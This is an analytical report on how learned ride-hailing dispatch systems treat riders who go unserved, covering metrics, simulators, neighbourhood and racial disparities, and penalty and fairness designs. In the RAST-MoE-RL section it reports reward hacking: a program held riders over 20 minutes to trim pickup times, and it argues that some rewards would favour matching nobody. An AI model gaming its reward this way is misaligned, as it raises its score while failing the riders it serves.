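| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Assigned to a driver | 800 | 700 |
| Completed | 720 | 665 |
| Completed, as a share of all requests | 72% | 66.5% |
| Completed, as a share of assigned requests | 90% | 95% |

With the change, 55 people lose their trip, yet the completion rate rises by five points if it is calculated over assigned requests. Dropping any group of requests with a completion rate below the current average raises the overall rate. Even if the 100 requests had each had an 85% chance of completion, dropping them would have raised the rate from 90% to 90.7%.

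Dropping hard assignments can be reasonable. In the example, 45 of the 100 would have failed after wasting a driver's time, and those drivers might now serve other people. But they would need to complete 55 extra trips to replace the ones that would have been completed. Only a count of all completed trips, or a completion rate based on all requests, would show whether they did.

GenMatch does not seem to have improved its completion rate in this way. In its live test, the completion rate rose by 3.86% and the number of completed trips by 3.84%, so the number of assigned requests must have been almost the same under the old and new systems. The mix of riders who made those requests could still have changed.

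Even a completion rate based on all requests can hide differences between areas. A rate of 72% could mean 72% everywhere, or it could mean 80% of 800 requests in the centre and 40% of 200 on the outskirts.

### How simulators decide when a rider gives up

A simulator can run two matching methods on the same requests and record what happens to each rider under both, which no live test can do. The results depend on the simulator's rule for when a rider has waited too long.

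One approach is to estimate this from real cancellations. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-Temporal Hierarchical Adaptive Dispatching for Ridesharing Systems*, used more than 3.5 million requests for shared rides that DiDi received in Beijing in October 2018. They divided waiting time into short intervals and calculated, for each one,

cancellation probability = requests cancelled during the interval ÷ requests still waiting when it began

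For example, if 1,000 requests are still waiting after 20 seconds and riders cancel 30 of them in the next 20 seconds, the probability for that interval is 3%. The simulator looks up each waiting rider's probability at the end of every interval and cancels the request with that probability.

This is better than guessing, because the chance of leaving can rise or fall as the wait goes on. But that chance depends only on waiting time, so a simulated rider outside a metro station at noon is as patient as one at the edge of the city at midnight, who may have no other way home. Cancellations in such a simulation can differ between areas only because requests wait longer for a match in some areas, or by chance. The probabilities also come from people who had chosen a shared ride, who may be more patient than other riders.

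A simpler approach is a fixed deadline. Zhao, Hu and Li (2026), in *RideGym*, present an open simulator of shared rides and test it on Manhattan, where a request disappears if it has no vehicle after three minutes. The next table compares this with the assumption that Ekbatani and colleagues made for Lyft, in which 1% of unmatched riders leave every three seconds:

| Time without a match | Riders gone, Lyft simulation | Riders gone, RideGym |
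|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18% | 0% |
| 2 minutes | 33% | 0% |
| 3 minutes | 45% | 100% |

A matching method that keeps riders waiting two minutes appears to do no harm in RideGym, but it would lose a third of them under the Lyft assumption. RideGym's deadline is also too strict for a patient rider in a quiet area, who might have taken a car that became free after five minutes. RideGym's tests match riders with cars once a minute, so each request gets only about three chances to be matched.

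### What RideGym found

Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,000 vehicles, each with four seats, and replayed trips from April 14, 2026. They report the service rate, which is the share of all requests that get a vehicle, separately from the completion rate, which is the share of all requests that finish within the simulated hour. These are some of the results for the evening peak, from 6 to 7 pm, with 11,219 requests:

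| Method | Service rate | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest available vehicle, one request at a time | 78% | 65% |
| Lowest total pickup distance (Hungarian method) | 74% | 60% |
| Gale–Shapley matching | 63% | 51% |
| CVNet's neural network | 79% | 65% |
| Assignment-Net, a neural network that tracks the order of stops | 87% | 77% |

The gap between the two columns comes from trips that are unfinished when the simulation stops after 60 minutes. It doesn't reflect cancellations after assignment, because riders in RideGym withdraw only while they have no vehicle. Someone who gets a car at 6:50 for a 15-minute trip counts as served but not completed. A method that takes shorter detours will finish more trips before time runs out, even if it serves no more people.

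The Gale–Shapley result is the most direct evidence of who goes unserved. The method ranks requests by price for each driver and drivers by distance for each request, then finds pairs that respect both rankings. It left about 4,100 requests without a vehicle, compared with about 2,400 when each request went to the nearest available vehicle. In a quiet hour from 10 to 11 am, with 6,863 requests, the two methods' service rates were nearly equal, at 93% and 94%.

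This suggests that favouring high fares can leave many people without a ride when vehicles are scarce. This is probably because prices in RideGym rise with distance and the number of passengers, so high-priced trips take up more seats for longer. But the paper does not report which requests failed, so we can't tell whether they were mostly short trips.

The CVNet row tests CVNet's network design rather than DiDi's system. Zhao and colleagues trained the network on their own reward, which gives credit for each trip and subtracts for travel time and detours, and let each vehicle refuse all the waiting requests so that it could turn down low-value trips.

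The rankings of the learned methods also depend on how they are made to try matches during training that they would not normally choose. One published approach forces random vehicle-request matches by setting their scores to infinity. Zhao and colleagues instead added a random amount to every score, in proportion to how much the scores varied. In the quiet hour, this change raised Assignment-Net's service rate from 75% to 96% and CVNet's from 88% to 96%. The table above uses Zhao and colleagues' approach. With infinite scores, CVNet's service rate at the evening peak was 75%, lower than that of the nearest-vehicle rule.

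RideGym can map service rates and the gap between supply and demand, so it could show which areas go unserved, but the published results are averages for all of Manhattan. The city's records give only the zone where a trip began or ended, and the simulator places each point at random within 500 metres of the zone's centre. A map therefore could not show real differences between streets in the same zone.

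### People who are missing from the records

Most of these simulators replay old requests. DiDi's 2020 simulator replayed requests from past days while simulating how drivers would move under a new policy. GenMatch's simulator does much the same with logs from three cities.

Replaying logged requests is a good way to compare methods under equal conditions, but it fixes demand in advance. Suppose a rider fails to get a car at 8:00 and 8:04 and succeeds at 8:08, so the log contains three requests from one person. If a new matching method serves the first request, the simulator still sends the other two, and the method has to find cars for a rider who has already left. And if the new method doesn't find a car for someone who actually got one on the first attempt, the simulated rider never tries again.

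Another problem with RideGym is that its New York data cover only completed trips. All 11,219 riders it simulates at the evening peak got a car in reality, so people who tried and failed to get one are missing. DiDi's Beijing data do include cancelled requests and the time of each cancellation.

Neither kind of record includes people who saw the price and closed the app, stopped using it months ago, or never had it. *Does ridesourcing respond to unplanned rail disruptions?* (2022) lists groups that critics say ride-hailing leaves out, including rural residents, people without smartphones, and households with little access to banking. According to *Disparities in ridesourcing demand for mobility resilience* (2020), studies consistently find that users are mostly young, male and highly educated, with higher incomes.

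This can make a badly served area look well served. For example, 100 people in a neighbourhood might want a ride one evening, but 60 of them might have stopped requesting rides after earlier requests failed. If the other 40 request a ride and 36 get one, the recorded service rate is 90%, although only 36% of the people who wanted a ride got one.

Comparisons between methods can also miss requests that none of the methods could serve. In GenMatch's simulations, every method received the same list of possible driver-request pairs, which an earlier system had filtered by pickup distance and service range. A request with no pairs left on the list goes unserved under every method, so it cannot affect which method looks best. Such requests may be among the hardest to serve.

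### What live tests could reveal

Live tests avoid the problems of simulated riders, but DiDi and Lyft have published mainly averages for whole cities or groups of cities. GenMatch's results are broken down by city and by how busy the period was. The completion rate rose by 5.4% and 4.5% in the two smaller cities and by 3.3% in the largest. This is encouraging because RLW, DiDi's 2022 system, did badly in small cities, but the results don't show whether service improved on the outskirts of any city.

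DiDi's 2022 paper includes maps of the learned driver values in two cities at 10 am, but no matching map of service rates. Places very close together sometimes had very different driver values. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues also suggest that RLW works best in compact, oval cities. It brought a smaller improvement in City II, which is long and narrow, with drivable areas that are patchy and far apart.

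In the same paper's simulations, RLW generally completed more requests than its predecessor, V1D3, when demand was high, but fewer at the beginning and end of the day. The team suspects that RLW learns more slowly at first. Someone who needs a ride at dawn could therefore do worse under RLW, even if it serves more people over the whole day.

The companies probably already have the data for a better analysis. Their tests alternate between two matching methods across a whole city, so every neighbourhood gets both. The companies could group requests by pickup area, destination or fare and compare service rates under each method.

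How fine the groups could be depends on the size of the test. DiDi's test covered about 6.1 million requests in City II and 190,000 in City VI. Suppose each city has 500 equally busy areas and drivers serve 80% of requests. If requests were independent of one another, the margin of error on the difference between two methods would be roughly:

| | 500 separate areas | Ten groups of areas |
|---|---|---|
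| City II | ±1.5 percentage points | ±0.2 percentage points |
| City VI | ±8 percentage points | ±1.2 percentage points |

The real margins would be wider, because rain or a concert affects many requests at once. Comparing ten groups, ordered from the busiest areas to the quietest, should still reveal any large losses on the outskirts.

### Waiting times by neighbourhood

Researchers outside the matching teams have compared neighbourhoods more directly. *HCRide* (2025) used more than a million ride-hailing orders to map average waits in 491 regions of Shenzhen. Waits differed considerably between the central business district and the suburbs. They also varied within regions, both between rush hour and midday and within each of those periods. In the team's earlier interviews, passengers cared most about how their wait compared with other people's nearby at about the same time.

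The Shenzhen map shows that service was unequal, but not why. A suburb may have longer waits because few drivers are there, because drivers avoid it, or because the matching sends nearby drivers elsewhere. *HCRide* also found that drivers prefer to work in particular places, such as near their homes, at airports or downtown.

Older research in the United States has mixed results. The two papers on mobility resilience summarise these findings:

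| City | Finding |
|---|---|
| Seattle | Longer waits at night in areas with a larger share of racial minorities, after adjusting for income |
| Seattle | Longer waits in areas with higher average incomes |
| Chicago | Longer waits in communities of colour |
| New York | Fewer pickups in lower-income areas |
| Atlanta | No significant link between estimated UberX or UberBLACK waits and race or income |
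| Los Angeles | About one more trip a month in low-income neighbourhoods, after controlling for residential location |

The two Seattle findings can both be true. Wealthier areas are often less dense, which would tend to lengthen waits. Areas with more minority residents could still have longer waits than other areas with similar incomes.

The measures also capture different things. Estimated waits mostly reflect how close the free drivers are, so they are evidence about supply but don't show whether a rider who requested a trip would have got one of those drivers. The New York and Los Angeles figures depend on demand as well as service, so a low number of pickups could mean that many requests failed or that few were made.

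These American studies date from 2016 to 2019, so they cannot show the effects of value-based matching, which Lyft introduced in 2021. They do show that some differences between neighbourhoods existed before then.

### Cancellations by race and access for wheelchair users

The evidence on cancellations points more clearly to drivers. *Spatial, Social and Data Gaps in On-Demand Mobility Services* (2023) reports a 2018 study by Brown that compared taxis with Uber and Lyft. Black riders faced more cancellations than white riders on all three, but the gap was much larger for taxis. The review gives figures of 73% for taxis and 4% for Uber and Lyft, which apparently show how much more likely a black rider's request was to be cancelled.

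This is evidence of discrimination in the service, but the study did not test a learned matching system. A learned system could still reproduce this discrimination. If drivers cancel more often on some riders, a model trained on past trips may predict a lower completion probability for them. RLW multiplies a match's score by that probability, and GenMatch uses predicted driver cancellations in its scores.

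Suppose a white rider's request has a 10% chance of cancellation. A 4% higher risk makes it 10.4% for a black rider, which lowers an RLW-style score by about 0.4%. If the review means 4 percentage points, the chance is 14% and the score falls by about 4%. If the risk is 73% higher, as in the taxi figure, the chance is 17.3% and the score falls by about 8%. Any of these drops could change which rider gets a driver when scores are close, but only the last two would do so often. The scores would differ only if the model had information that distinguishes the riders, such as their own history of cancelled trips. DiDi and Lyft have not published predicted completion rates by race.

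Value-based matching could also improve service in some neighbourhoods that drivers avoid. According to the same review, taxi drivers lose earnings when they avoid certain neighbourhoods, and they discriminate less between neighbourhoods as they gain experience. A driver value function is learned from earnings, so it could assign a high value to an avoided area that pays well, and the system could then send drivers there. Enough drivers would first have to go there to produce the earnings records.

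For wheelchair users, supply is a more basic obstacle. *Spatial, Social and Data Gaps in On-Demand Mobility Services* notes that it is illegal to discriminate against people who request a wheelchair-accessible ride, but that services still overlook people with disabilities. A rider who cannot leave the wheelchair needs a vehicle that can carry it. If only one driver in 50 has such a vehicle, a rider with 50 free drivers nearby has one possible match on average. The platform has to rule out the other 49 before it calculates any scores, so changing the scoring formula would do little for this rider. Adding accessible vehicles would help, as would a rule that keeps some of them free.

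### Separating the causes

Company records could distinguish these causes much better than public data. Suppose riders in one suburb make 100 requests in an evening:

| What happened | Requests | Most direct cause |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable driver was in range before the rider left | 25 | Supply |
| Drivers in range went to other riders or stayed idle | 10 | Dispatch |
| Drivers refused the request or cancelled | 10 | Drivers' choices |
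| The rider cancelled after a driver accepted | 5 | Often a long pickup |
| The trip was completed | 50 | |

Public trip records would contain only the 50 completed trips. With the full table, we could attribute 10 of the 50 failures directly to dispatch. But matching by pickup distance might also have left some of those 10 riders waiting, because a driver near them can be even closer to someone else.

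The 25 failures attributed to supply may also be partly due to dispatch, if the platform rarely accepts trips that would bring drivers into the suburb. To measure the effect of a learned system, a company would need to produce this table for the same suburb under both the learned system and a simpler one, running each long enough for drivers' locations to reflect its decisions.

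## Can a penalty for waiting or for lost requests remove the incentive?

DiDi's and Lyft's value-based formulas deduct nothing when a rider leaves without a trip, so an obvious remedy is to add a penalty to the software's objective. Researchers have tried penalizing each minute that riders wait and each request that the platform loses. A waiting penalty is simpler, but on its own it can make losing a rider count as a gain.

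### How a waiting charge can reward losing a rider

Suppose the system loses one point for every minute between a request and the pickup. It loses 8 points if a rider gets a car after 8 minutes, but only 3 if the same rider gives up after 3 minutes, because the penalty stops growing when the rider cancels. The system scores 5 points higher when it loses the rider, so the designer has to add a penalty of more than 5 points for the cancellation.

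The departure charge must be larger for riders who are harder to reach. Suppose a car would take 20 minutes to reach someone on the edge of the city, and that person gives up after 3. At one point per minute of waiting, the system avoids 17 points of waiting penalty. A departure charge of 10 points would remove the incentive to let the first rider leave, but not this one.

RideGym's reward has a related problem. Zhao and colleagues subtract expected time only for requests that get a vehicle, so a request left in the pool adds no penalty. The expected time also appears to run from the moment of the request. If so, of two riders with the same trip and pickup time, the one who has waited two minutes longer gets the lower score.

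Tang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *RAST-MoE-RL*, tested how much the weights on waiting matter. Their program repeatedly decides, for each zone of San Francisco, whether to match riders now or hold them for a better pairing. Its reward subtracts the time riders spend waiting for a match and the time they spend waiting for the car. These are the test results for one version of the program, trained with different weights on the two kinds of waiting:

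| Weight on match wait : pickup wait | Average wait for a match | Average wait for pickup |
|---|---|---|
| 8:1 | 0 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 4:1 | 4.3 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| 1:1 | 4.7 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| 1:4 | 23 minutes | 8.4 minutes |
| 1:8 | 37 minutes | 7.6 minutes |
| Adaptive penalty | 3.0 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

When the reward weighted pickup time heavily, the program held riders for more than 20 minutes to shorten their pickups by seconds. Tang and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the program improves its score without improving the service. They warn the same weighting can lead a program to reject distant riders. To correct this, they add a penalty that grows while more than 5% of requests are late and shrinks when fewer are.

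In the published model, held requests keep waiting and the reward has no term for a rider who leaves, so the failures are easy to see. If riders left at the rate Ekbatani and colleagues assume for Lyft, a platform that matched nobody would record an average wait of five minutes, while the adaptive version's two waits add up to almost 12 minutes. A program that weighted both kinds of waiting equally and had no penalty for departures would therefore score best by matching nobody.

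The 5% limit might not prevent this, because a rider who leaves before the lateness threshold is never counted as late. The designer would have to count riders who leave as violations too.

### How large must the charge be?

A charge on the lost request itself avoids this problem. The earlier example of riders A and B shows how large the charge would have to be. The advantage of sending the free driver was $32 for A and −$3 for B.

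Let *c* be the charge for a lost request and *q* the added chance of losing the rider if the platform doesn't match them now. Suppose B has a 70% chance of leaving without a trip if the platform passes them over, and a 10% chance of cancelling if it finds them a driver. Then *q* is 0.6. Passing B over carries an extra expected charge of 0.6*c*, so the platform does better to match whenever

advantage + q × c > 0

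For B, this means −3 + 0.6*c* > 0, so the charge must exceed $5. If a second driver is idle at the kerb, a modest charge is enough to get B a ride.

The charge must be much larger for B to get the only driver instead of A. Suppose A is more patient, with a *q* of 0.2. B's score is higher only if −3 + 0.6*c* exceeds 32 + 0.2*c*, which requires a charge above $87.50, nearly 11 times B's fare.

| Charge per lost request | A's score | B's score | If there is one driver | If there are two drivers |
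|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $32 | −$3 | A gets the ride | Only A gets a ride |
| $10 | $34 | $3 | A gets the ride | Both get rides |
| $50 | $42 | $27 | A gets the ride | Both get rides |
| $100 | $52 | $57 | B gets the ride | Both get rides |

Choosing B over A gives up $35 to serve an average of 0.4 more riders, which is $87.50 per extra rider. If A and B were equally likely to leave, a charge of any size would add the same amount to both scores and leave their order unchanged. A uniform charge can therefore secure a match when a driver is free, but it hardly changes which riders go unserved when drivers are scarce.

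The formula also requires *q* to be measured over the whole wait that B faces. A platform that matches every two seconds could easily use the chance that B leaves before the next batch instead, which is about 0.67% at the rate assumed for Lyft. With that figure, B would get the idle driver only if the charge exceeded about $450. At a charge of $10, the platform would pass B over in every batch until B gave up, because the risk of losing B before the next batch would look tiny each time.

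The charge must apply both before and after assignment. If it covered only riders who leave before assignment, the platform could avoid it by matching B with a driver 20 minutes away and letting B cancel later. If it covered only cancellations after assignment, the platform could avoid it by never matching riders who seem likely to cancel.

Even a charge that covers both stages gives less protection to a rider with a distant pickup. If that rider has a 40% chance of cancelling after a match and a 70% chance of leaving without one, *q* is 0.3. With the same advantage of −$3, the charge would have to exceed $10.

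### What if the system learns from the charge?

So far, the penalty has changed only the score of a match, not the driver values. A designer could instead put the penalty into the objective the system learns from. For a fixed set of requests, deducting *c* for every lost request is equivalent to adding *c* for every completed trip, because the two totals differ by *c* times the number of requests, which matching can't change.

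The bonus would then apply to B's trip and every later trip the driver makes. This matters when drivers are so scarce that each of those later riders would otherwise go without a ride. In the earlier example, if other trips cost $12 on average, a driver who stays put carries about 1.67 people, and one who takes B carries 1.75, including B. Taking B costs $3 and serves about 0.083 more people, so the charge must exceed $36 to make taking B worthwhile, even if B is certain to leave otherwise.

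If other trips cost only $10, the driver serves slightly more people by staying, so a larger charge increases the incentive to leave B behind. This is defensible if the aim is to serve as many people as possible, but it doesn't help B. When drivers are plentiful, others could carry the later riders anyway, so the simpler rule, with its $5 threshold, is more accurate.

### Learning when to match

Match timing is one of the few areas in which reinforcement learning systems directly minimise riders' waiting. Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A timely match for ride-hailing and ride-pooling services*, developed the method they had first described in *Timing the Match*. Each second, their program decides whether to run the matching for the whole of Manhattan or let more riders and drivers accumulate. The reward is the negative of

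φ × (waiting time of unmatched riders) + (pickup time of matched riders)

where φ sets how much a minute without a driver counts relative to a minute spent waiting for the car.

Simulated riders cancel after five minutes without a driver, but the reward includes no penalty for cancellations. If waiting to be assigned a driver and waiting for pickup count equally, a rider who cancels at the deadline adds a waiting penalty of 300 seconds. A rider who is assigned a driver after 15 seconds adds a larger penalty if the pickup takes more than 285 seconds. The average pickup in the tests took 247 seconds, so losing a rider whose pickup would have been somewhat longer than average would have added a smaller penalty than serving them.

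The program cannot easily exploit this, because it controls only the timing and can't hold back one distant rider without holding everyone else.

When trained on this reward alone, the program ended up waiting repeatedly instead of matching. This was not a successful exploit, because its total reward fell early in training and stayed low. Bao and colleagues attribute this to sparse feedback, since the program received feedback on pickup times only when it ran a match. They added *potential-based reward shaping*, which gives feedback at every step on how the total pickup time would change if the program matched now. The added rewards speed up learning, but they cancel out over each ten-minute run, so the goal doesn't change and there is still no penalty for lost riders.

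The next table compares the learned timing with fixed intervals. The last column is a rough estimate of how many riders would leave before a match, using the rate assumed for Lyft and treating every rider's wait as the average.

| When matching runs | Wait for a match | Wait for pickup | Total | Riders gone before a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every second | 1.7 s | 300.7 s | 302.4 s | Under 1% |
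| Every 15 seconds | 16.7 s | 252.0 s | 268.7 s | 5% |
| Every 30 seconds | 31.1 s | 245.6 s | 276.7 s | 10% |
| Every 60 seconds | 62.5 s | 235.4 s | 298.0 s | 19% |
| Learned timing | 15.3 s | 247.2 s | 262.5 s | 5% |

Bao and colleagues report that learned timing reduced total waiting by 3.1% compared with the best fixed interval, although the averages in the table imply 2.3%. For shared rides, the reduction was about 20%.

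Total waiting time is nearly the same whether matching runs every second or every minute. But under the Lyft assumption, almost a fifth of riders would cancel before they had a driver if matching ran every minute. Hardly any would cancel at that stage if it ran every second, but the longer pickups would probably cause more cancellations later. A designer needs the cancellation rates before and after a driver is assigned to choose between the two intervals, and the paper reports neither. Probably few riders cancelled in the simulation, since most had a driver long before the five-minute limit.

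Delaying matches doesn't always increase cancellations. DiDi's EXHOLD holds back only selected driver-request pairs, and Liu and colleagues report that the average time from request to acceptance fell by 1.8% in its live test. An offer that a driver is likely to refuse also wastes the rider's time, so holding it back can speed up the match.

### What other designs do when a rider leaves

Three more designs handle departures in different ways. *Wait to be Faster* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) groups riders into shared cars. In *Deep reinforcement learning for the dynamic vehicle dispatching problem* (Cordeiro and Pitombeira-Neto, 2023), the dispatcher makes a decision whenever a request arrives or a vehicle becomes free. *A large-scale multi-rider matching problem with reneging passengers* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) models a queue for shared rides at a transport hub such as an airport.

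| Design | When riders leave | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-car grouping | When they can no longer arrive on time, or earlier if they cancel | A charge for a rejected rider |
| Event-based dispatcher | After a random limit on their patience | No charge, but a bonus for each assigned request |
| Transport hub queue | At random while they wait for someone to share with | A penalty for each departure |

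Zhong and colleagues remove the incentive to reject riders to avoid waiting penalties by setting the penalty for a rejection equal to the longest wait that would still have allowed an on-time arrival. Suppose a rider must arrive within 30 minutes and the direct trip takes 20, which leaves 10 minutes of slack. If the rider waits 3 minutes for a group and the detour adds 4, the penalty is 7 points for serving them and 10 for rejecting them. A served rider's waiting and detour can never add up to more than the slack, so the penalty for rejection is never smaller than the penalty for service.

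Their learning rule differs slightly, in that it treats an early cancellation as an expired request "for simplification" and deducts only the minutes the rider had waited, but adds a bonus equal to the slack when the rider gets a car. In the example, serving the rider scores 10 − 7 = +3, while a cancellation after three minutes scores −3, so the bonus works like a departure charge.

This charge may be smaller for short trips. Deadlines in the experiments use a scale factor between 1.2 and 1.8. If that factor multiplies the direct travel time, a factor of 1.4 gives a 10-minute trip 4 minutes of slack and a 40-minute trip 16 minutes. The charge for rejecting the rider with the short trip would then be a quarter as large.

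Cordeiro and Pitombeira-Neto reward each assignment with the estimated trip time plus a constant, *b*. Cancellations carry no direct penalty, but a bonus for serving a request works much like a penalty for losing one. A larger *b* also favors shorter trips. If we ignore pickups and discounting, three 10-minute trips together earn 30 points when *b* is zero, the same as one 30-minute trip. When *b* is 5, the three short trips earn 45 points and the long one earns 35.

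They tested the system on Uber and Lyft trips in Brooklyn, with random limits on riders' patience and drivers who sometimes refused. With one vehicle for every 200 daily requests, the cancellation rate was about 13% lower than under the simple rules they compared it with, and average waits were about half as long as when the nearest vehicle was sent. With twice as many vehicles, the cancellation rate was about 9% lower. The paper does not compare different values of *b*, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the bonus.

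One of those simple rules served whoever had waited longest. With one vehicle for every 50 requests, its average waits were similar to the learned system's, but more riders cancelled. The rule is fair in one sense, but it can send a driver to a patient rider while a less patient one cancels.

Fu and colleagues are the most explicit about charging for a departure, but their lost passengers may still get a ride. Someone who tires of waiting to share takes a car alone or another form of transport. The platform still earns a reward from this trip and pays a penalty of

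C = −ζ ln μ

where μ is the rate at which that type of passenger loses patience, per minute, and ζ scales the penalty. For patient passengers, with μ at 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3ζ. For impatient ones, with μ at 0.5, it is about 0.7ζ.

*A Restless Bandit Model for Dynamic Ride Matching with Reneging Travelers* (2021) sets a larger penalty for losing people who wait longer before leaving, on the grounds that they are likely to be more upset. This is a reasonable measure of annoyance, but it gives the platform less incentive to serve the people who leave soonest, because losing them carries the smallest penalty. Fu and colleagues also assume that passengers going further are more patient, so the penalty for losing someone with a short trip tends to be smaller.

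### Who decides what a lost rider costs?

Fu and colleagues try values of ζ from 1 to 10, and their model does not determine which is right. At DiDi, engineers made the choice for EXHOLD. Liu and colleagues set its penalties using past cancellation rates and the likely effect on the business. Riders' cancellations carry the heavier penalties partly because riders' bad experiences are harder to model from past data. The team also tried two alternatives, with these changes relative to DiDi's previous rules:

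| Heavier penalty for | Completion rate | Rider cancellations after acceptance | Driver cancellations after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders' cancellations (EXHOLD) | +0.49% | −1.99% | −0.92% |
| Neither | +0.25% | −1.45% | −0.97% |
| Drivers' cancellations | +0.33% | −1.20% | −1.06% |

The penalties had roughly the intended effect, though the differences are small. The penalties don't depend on the fare, so losing an $8 trip counts as much as losing a $40 one. But EXHOLD only decides how long to delay a pair, and the matching system that runs afterward can still prioritize the $40 trip.

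DiDi has since replaced these penalties with ALIGN-HOLD's learned score. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single set of weights needs frequent adjustment, because people's preferences about waiting, destinations and fares vary by place and time. The new method still relies on a judgement, which is to treat all failures alike. Zhang and colleagues chose this to avoid setting trade-offs by hand, but as a result the comparisons never directly train the system to treat losing a rider after ten minutes as worse than losing one after ten seconds.

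ALIGN-HOLD also discards some feedback that is weak evidence of match quality, such as a cancellation caused by a change in the rider's plans. The break-even rule handles such cases more simply. If the rider would have cancelled whatever the platform did, that risk adds nothing to *q* and doesn't affect the choice.

The relative size of the penalties for riders' and drivers' time also matters. In the model from *Dispatching and Pricing in Two-Sided Spatial Queues* (2025), the platform should dispatch drivers readily if the penalty for a rider in the queue is higher than the penalty for a driver, and let more riders queue if it is lower, so that pickups become shorter. With penalties of 2 for a rider and 3 for a driver, each dispatch immediately raises the running penalty by 1, so making riders wait can be optimal under the platform's objective.

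A company could base the charge on the profit it expects to lose. In the earlier example, B's two weekly trips together were worth $300 a year to the platform. If a failed request raised the chance of losing B for the year by 2 percentage points, the charge would be $6, just enough to get B an idle driver. But a charge based on profit wouldn't protect B if B took only the unprofitable trip home. The company would then need another reason to set a charge, such as a public commitment to serve everyone or a regulator's requirement. It could also set a higher charge in badly served areas, which would make the penalty a fairness rule.

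### Prices and cancellations

A higher fare can also make B's trip worthwhile, but then B covers the loss instead of the platform. Wang, Wang and colleagues study how fares and cancellations interact in *Order dispatching strategy and pricing scheme in ride-sourcing markets* (2025). In their model, the platform doesn't know exactly how much each rider values a trip or how much each driver wants to earn, so either may turn down a match.

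If fares rise in proportion to distance, riders and drivers are more likely to both accept longer trips, and accounting for cancellations does not change the dispatch order. If fares rise faster or slower than distance, acceptance generally becomes less likely beyond a certain trip length, and the platform prioritizes trips of intermediate length. Accounting for cancellations does not move the shortest trips to the front in either case.

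Their numerical experiments favour combining different fare schedules for short, intermediate and long trips. For short trips, the best fare seems to be one that rises more slowly than distance, which means a higher price per kilometre than on longer trips. This would raise the score of someone like B, if B still accepts the price.

A platform that sets prices could also raise them to avoid a charge on lost requests. Suppose it faces a $10 charge if B requests a ride and doesn't get one. It could quote B $15 instead of $8. If B closes the app without requesting a ride, the platform avoids the charge.

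This gap can arise whenever a model counts only people who have accepted a price. *Joint pricing and matching for dynamic high-capacity ride-sharing considering passengers' choice uncertainty* (2026), for example, defines waiting passengers as those who have accepted an upfront price but do not yet have a vehicle, which excludes anyone who rejects the price. It assumes that waiting passengers leave after a while, such as ten minutes, and never cancel once matched. Penalizing the platform for every rejected quote would close the gap, but it would also count people who were only checking the price.

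## Can dispatch be made to serve every area at a similar rate?

Penalizing every lost request equally hardly changes who goes without a ride when drivers are scarce, because it raises every rider's score by the same amount. Several researchers have built the service rate into the matching, so that a rider's score depends on how often the platform has served similar requests. This method counts every unserved request, including those no driver saw.

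### A bonus for groups that have fallen behind

*Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh, 2023) proposes Simple Incentives, a method that works on top of an existing matching system. The authors designed it for shared rides, but it applies equally to cars that take one rider at a time.

The method divides the city into areas and groups requests by pickup and drop-off area, so a trip from the centre to a suburb and the trip back belong to different groups. It keeps a running service rate z<sub>g</sub> for each group *g*, and the average of these rates, z̄. The average is unweighted, so a group with ten requests counts as much as one with ten thousand.

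The goal is equal rates, and Kumar and colleagues measure the distance from that goal by the variance:

var = (1/n) Σ (z<sub>g</sub> − z̄)², summed over the *n* groups

Ideally, each possible match would gain points according to how much it reduced this variance. The exact calculation is circular, because the matches depend on the scores, the scores on the service rates, and the service rates on the matches. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat z̄ as fixed during a batch and ignore how one car's assignment affects the others. They also assume that serving one request raises the service rate by the same small amount in every group. The edge weight for request *i* and driver *j* then becomes

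w′<sub>ij</sub> = w<sub>ij</sub> + β × (z̄ − z<sub>g(i)</sub>)

where g(i) is the group that request *i* belongs to and β sets how much fairness counts. A car that takes several requests at once gets the sum of their bonuses.

The least realistic assumption is that one more trip raises every group's rate by the same amount. It raises the rate of a group with 10 requests by 10 percentage points, but that of a group with 1,000 requests by only 0.1. If both groups were equally far behind, strictly minimising the variance would give a rider in the small group a bonus 100 times as large as a rider in the large one. The simplified formula would give both riders the same bonus, which seems fairer to them as individuals.

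Groups above the average get a negative bonus, or penalty. A variant called SI(+) keeps only the positive bonuses.

### When does the bonus change the match?

Suppose that in each batch, one free driver can reach two riders, one in the centre who scores 1.5 and one in a suburb who scores 1.2. The centre's service rate is 80% and β is 2.

| Suburb's service rate | Centre rider's score | Suburban rider's score | Who gets the driver | Who gets the driver under SI(+) |
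|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 | 1.2 | Centre | Centre |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.3 | Centre | Centre |
| 60% | 1.3 | 1.4 | Suburb | Centre |
| 40% | 1.1 | 1.6 | Suburb | Suburb |

The suburban rider gets the driver when β times the gap between the two rates exceeds 0.3, the original difference in scores. With β at 2, the gap must exceed 15 percentage points. Under SI(+), the centre rider keeps the full 1.5, so the gap must exceed 30 points.

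The rule does not make the rates equal. Once the suburb's rate is within 15 points of the centre's, centre riders start winning drivers again, so the gap would settle at about 15 points. Raising β to 20 would shrink it to 1.5 points.

In the earlier example, rider A scored $32 and rider B scored −$3. If A's group has a service rate of 80% and B's has 50%, B gets a driver who would otherwise be idle when β is above $20. If only one driver is available, B gets that driver instead of A when β is above about $117. Unlike a uniform charge, the bonus can move B ahead of A even if both are equally likely to leave.

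### How well did it work?

Kumar and colleagues simulated 24 hours of shared rides in Manhattan, using yellow-taxi records and 1,000 cars. They grouped requests by the neighbourhoods where trips began and ended. The simulation dropped any request that wasn't assigned a car in its first one-minute batch, so no rider waited for a second batch.

They added the bonus to four matching methods, including NeurADP, which uses a neural network to estimate future value. They measured fairness by the lowest service rate of any group and by the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all rates are equal. For each method, they looked for the fairest result that kept at least 95% of the original total service rate. If a method had served 80% of requests, this limit would allow a fall to 76%, or 40 fewer requests served per 1,000. Fairness to riders improved under all four methods.

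Every request in these tests counted equally, regardless of fare. DiDi's and Lyft's scores include fares, so a bonus could have to overcome larger differences there, and doing so could reduce overall performance more.

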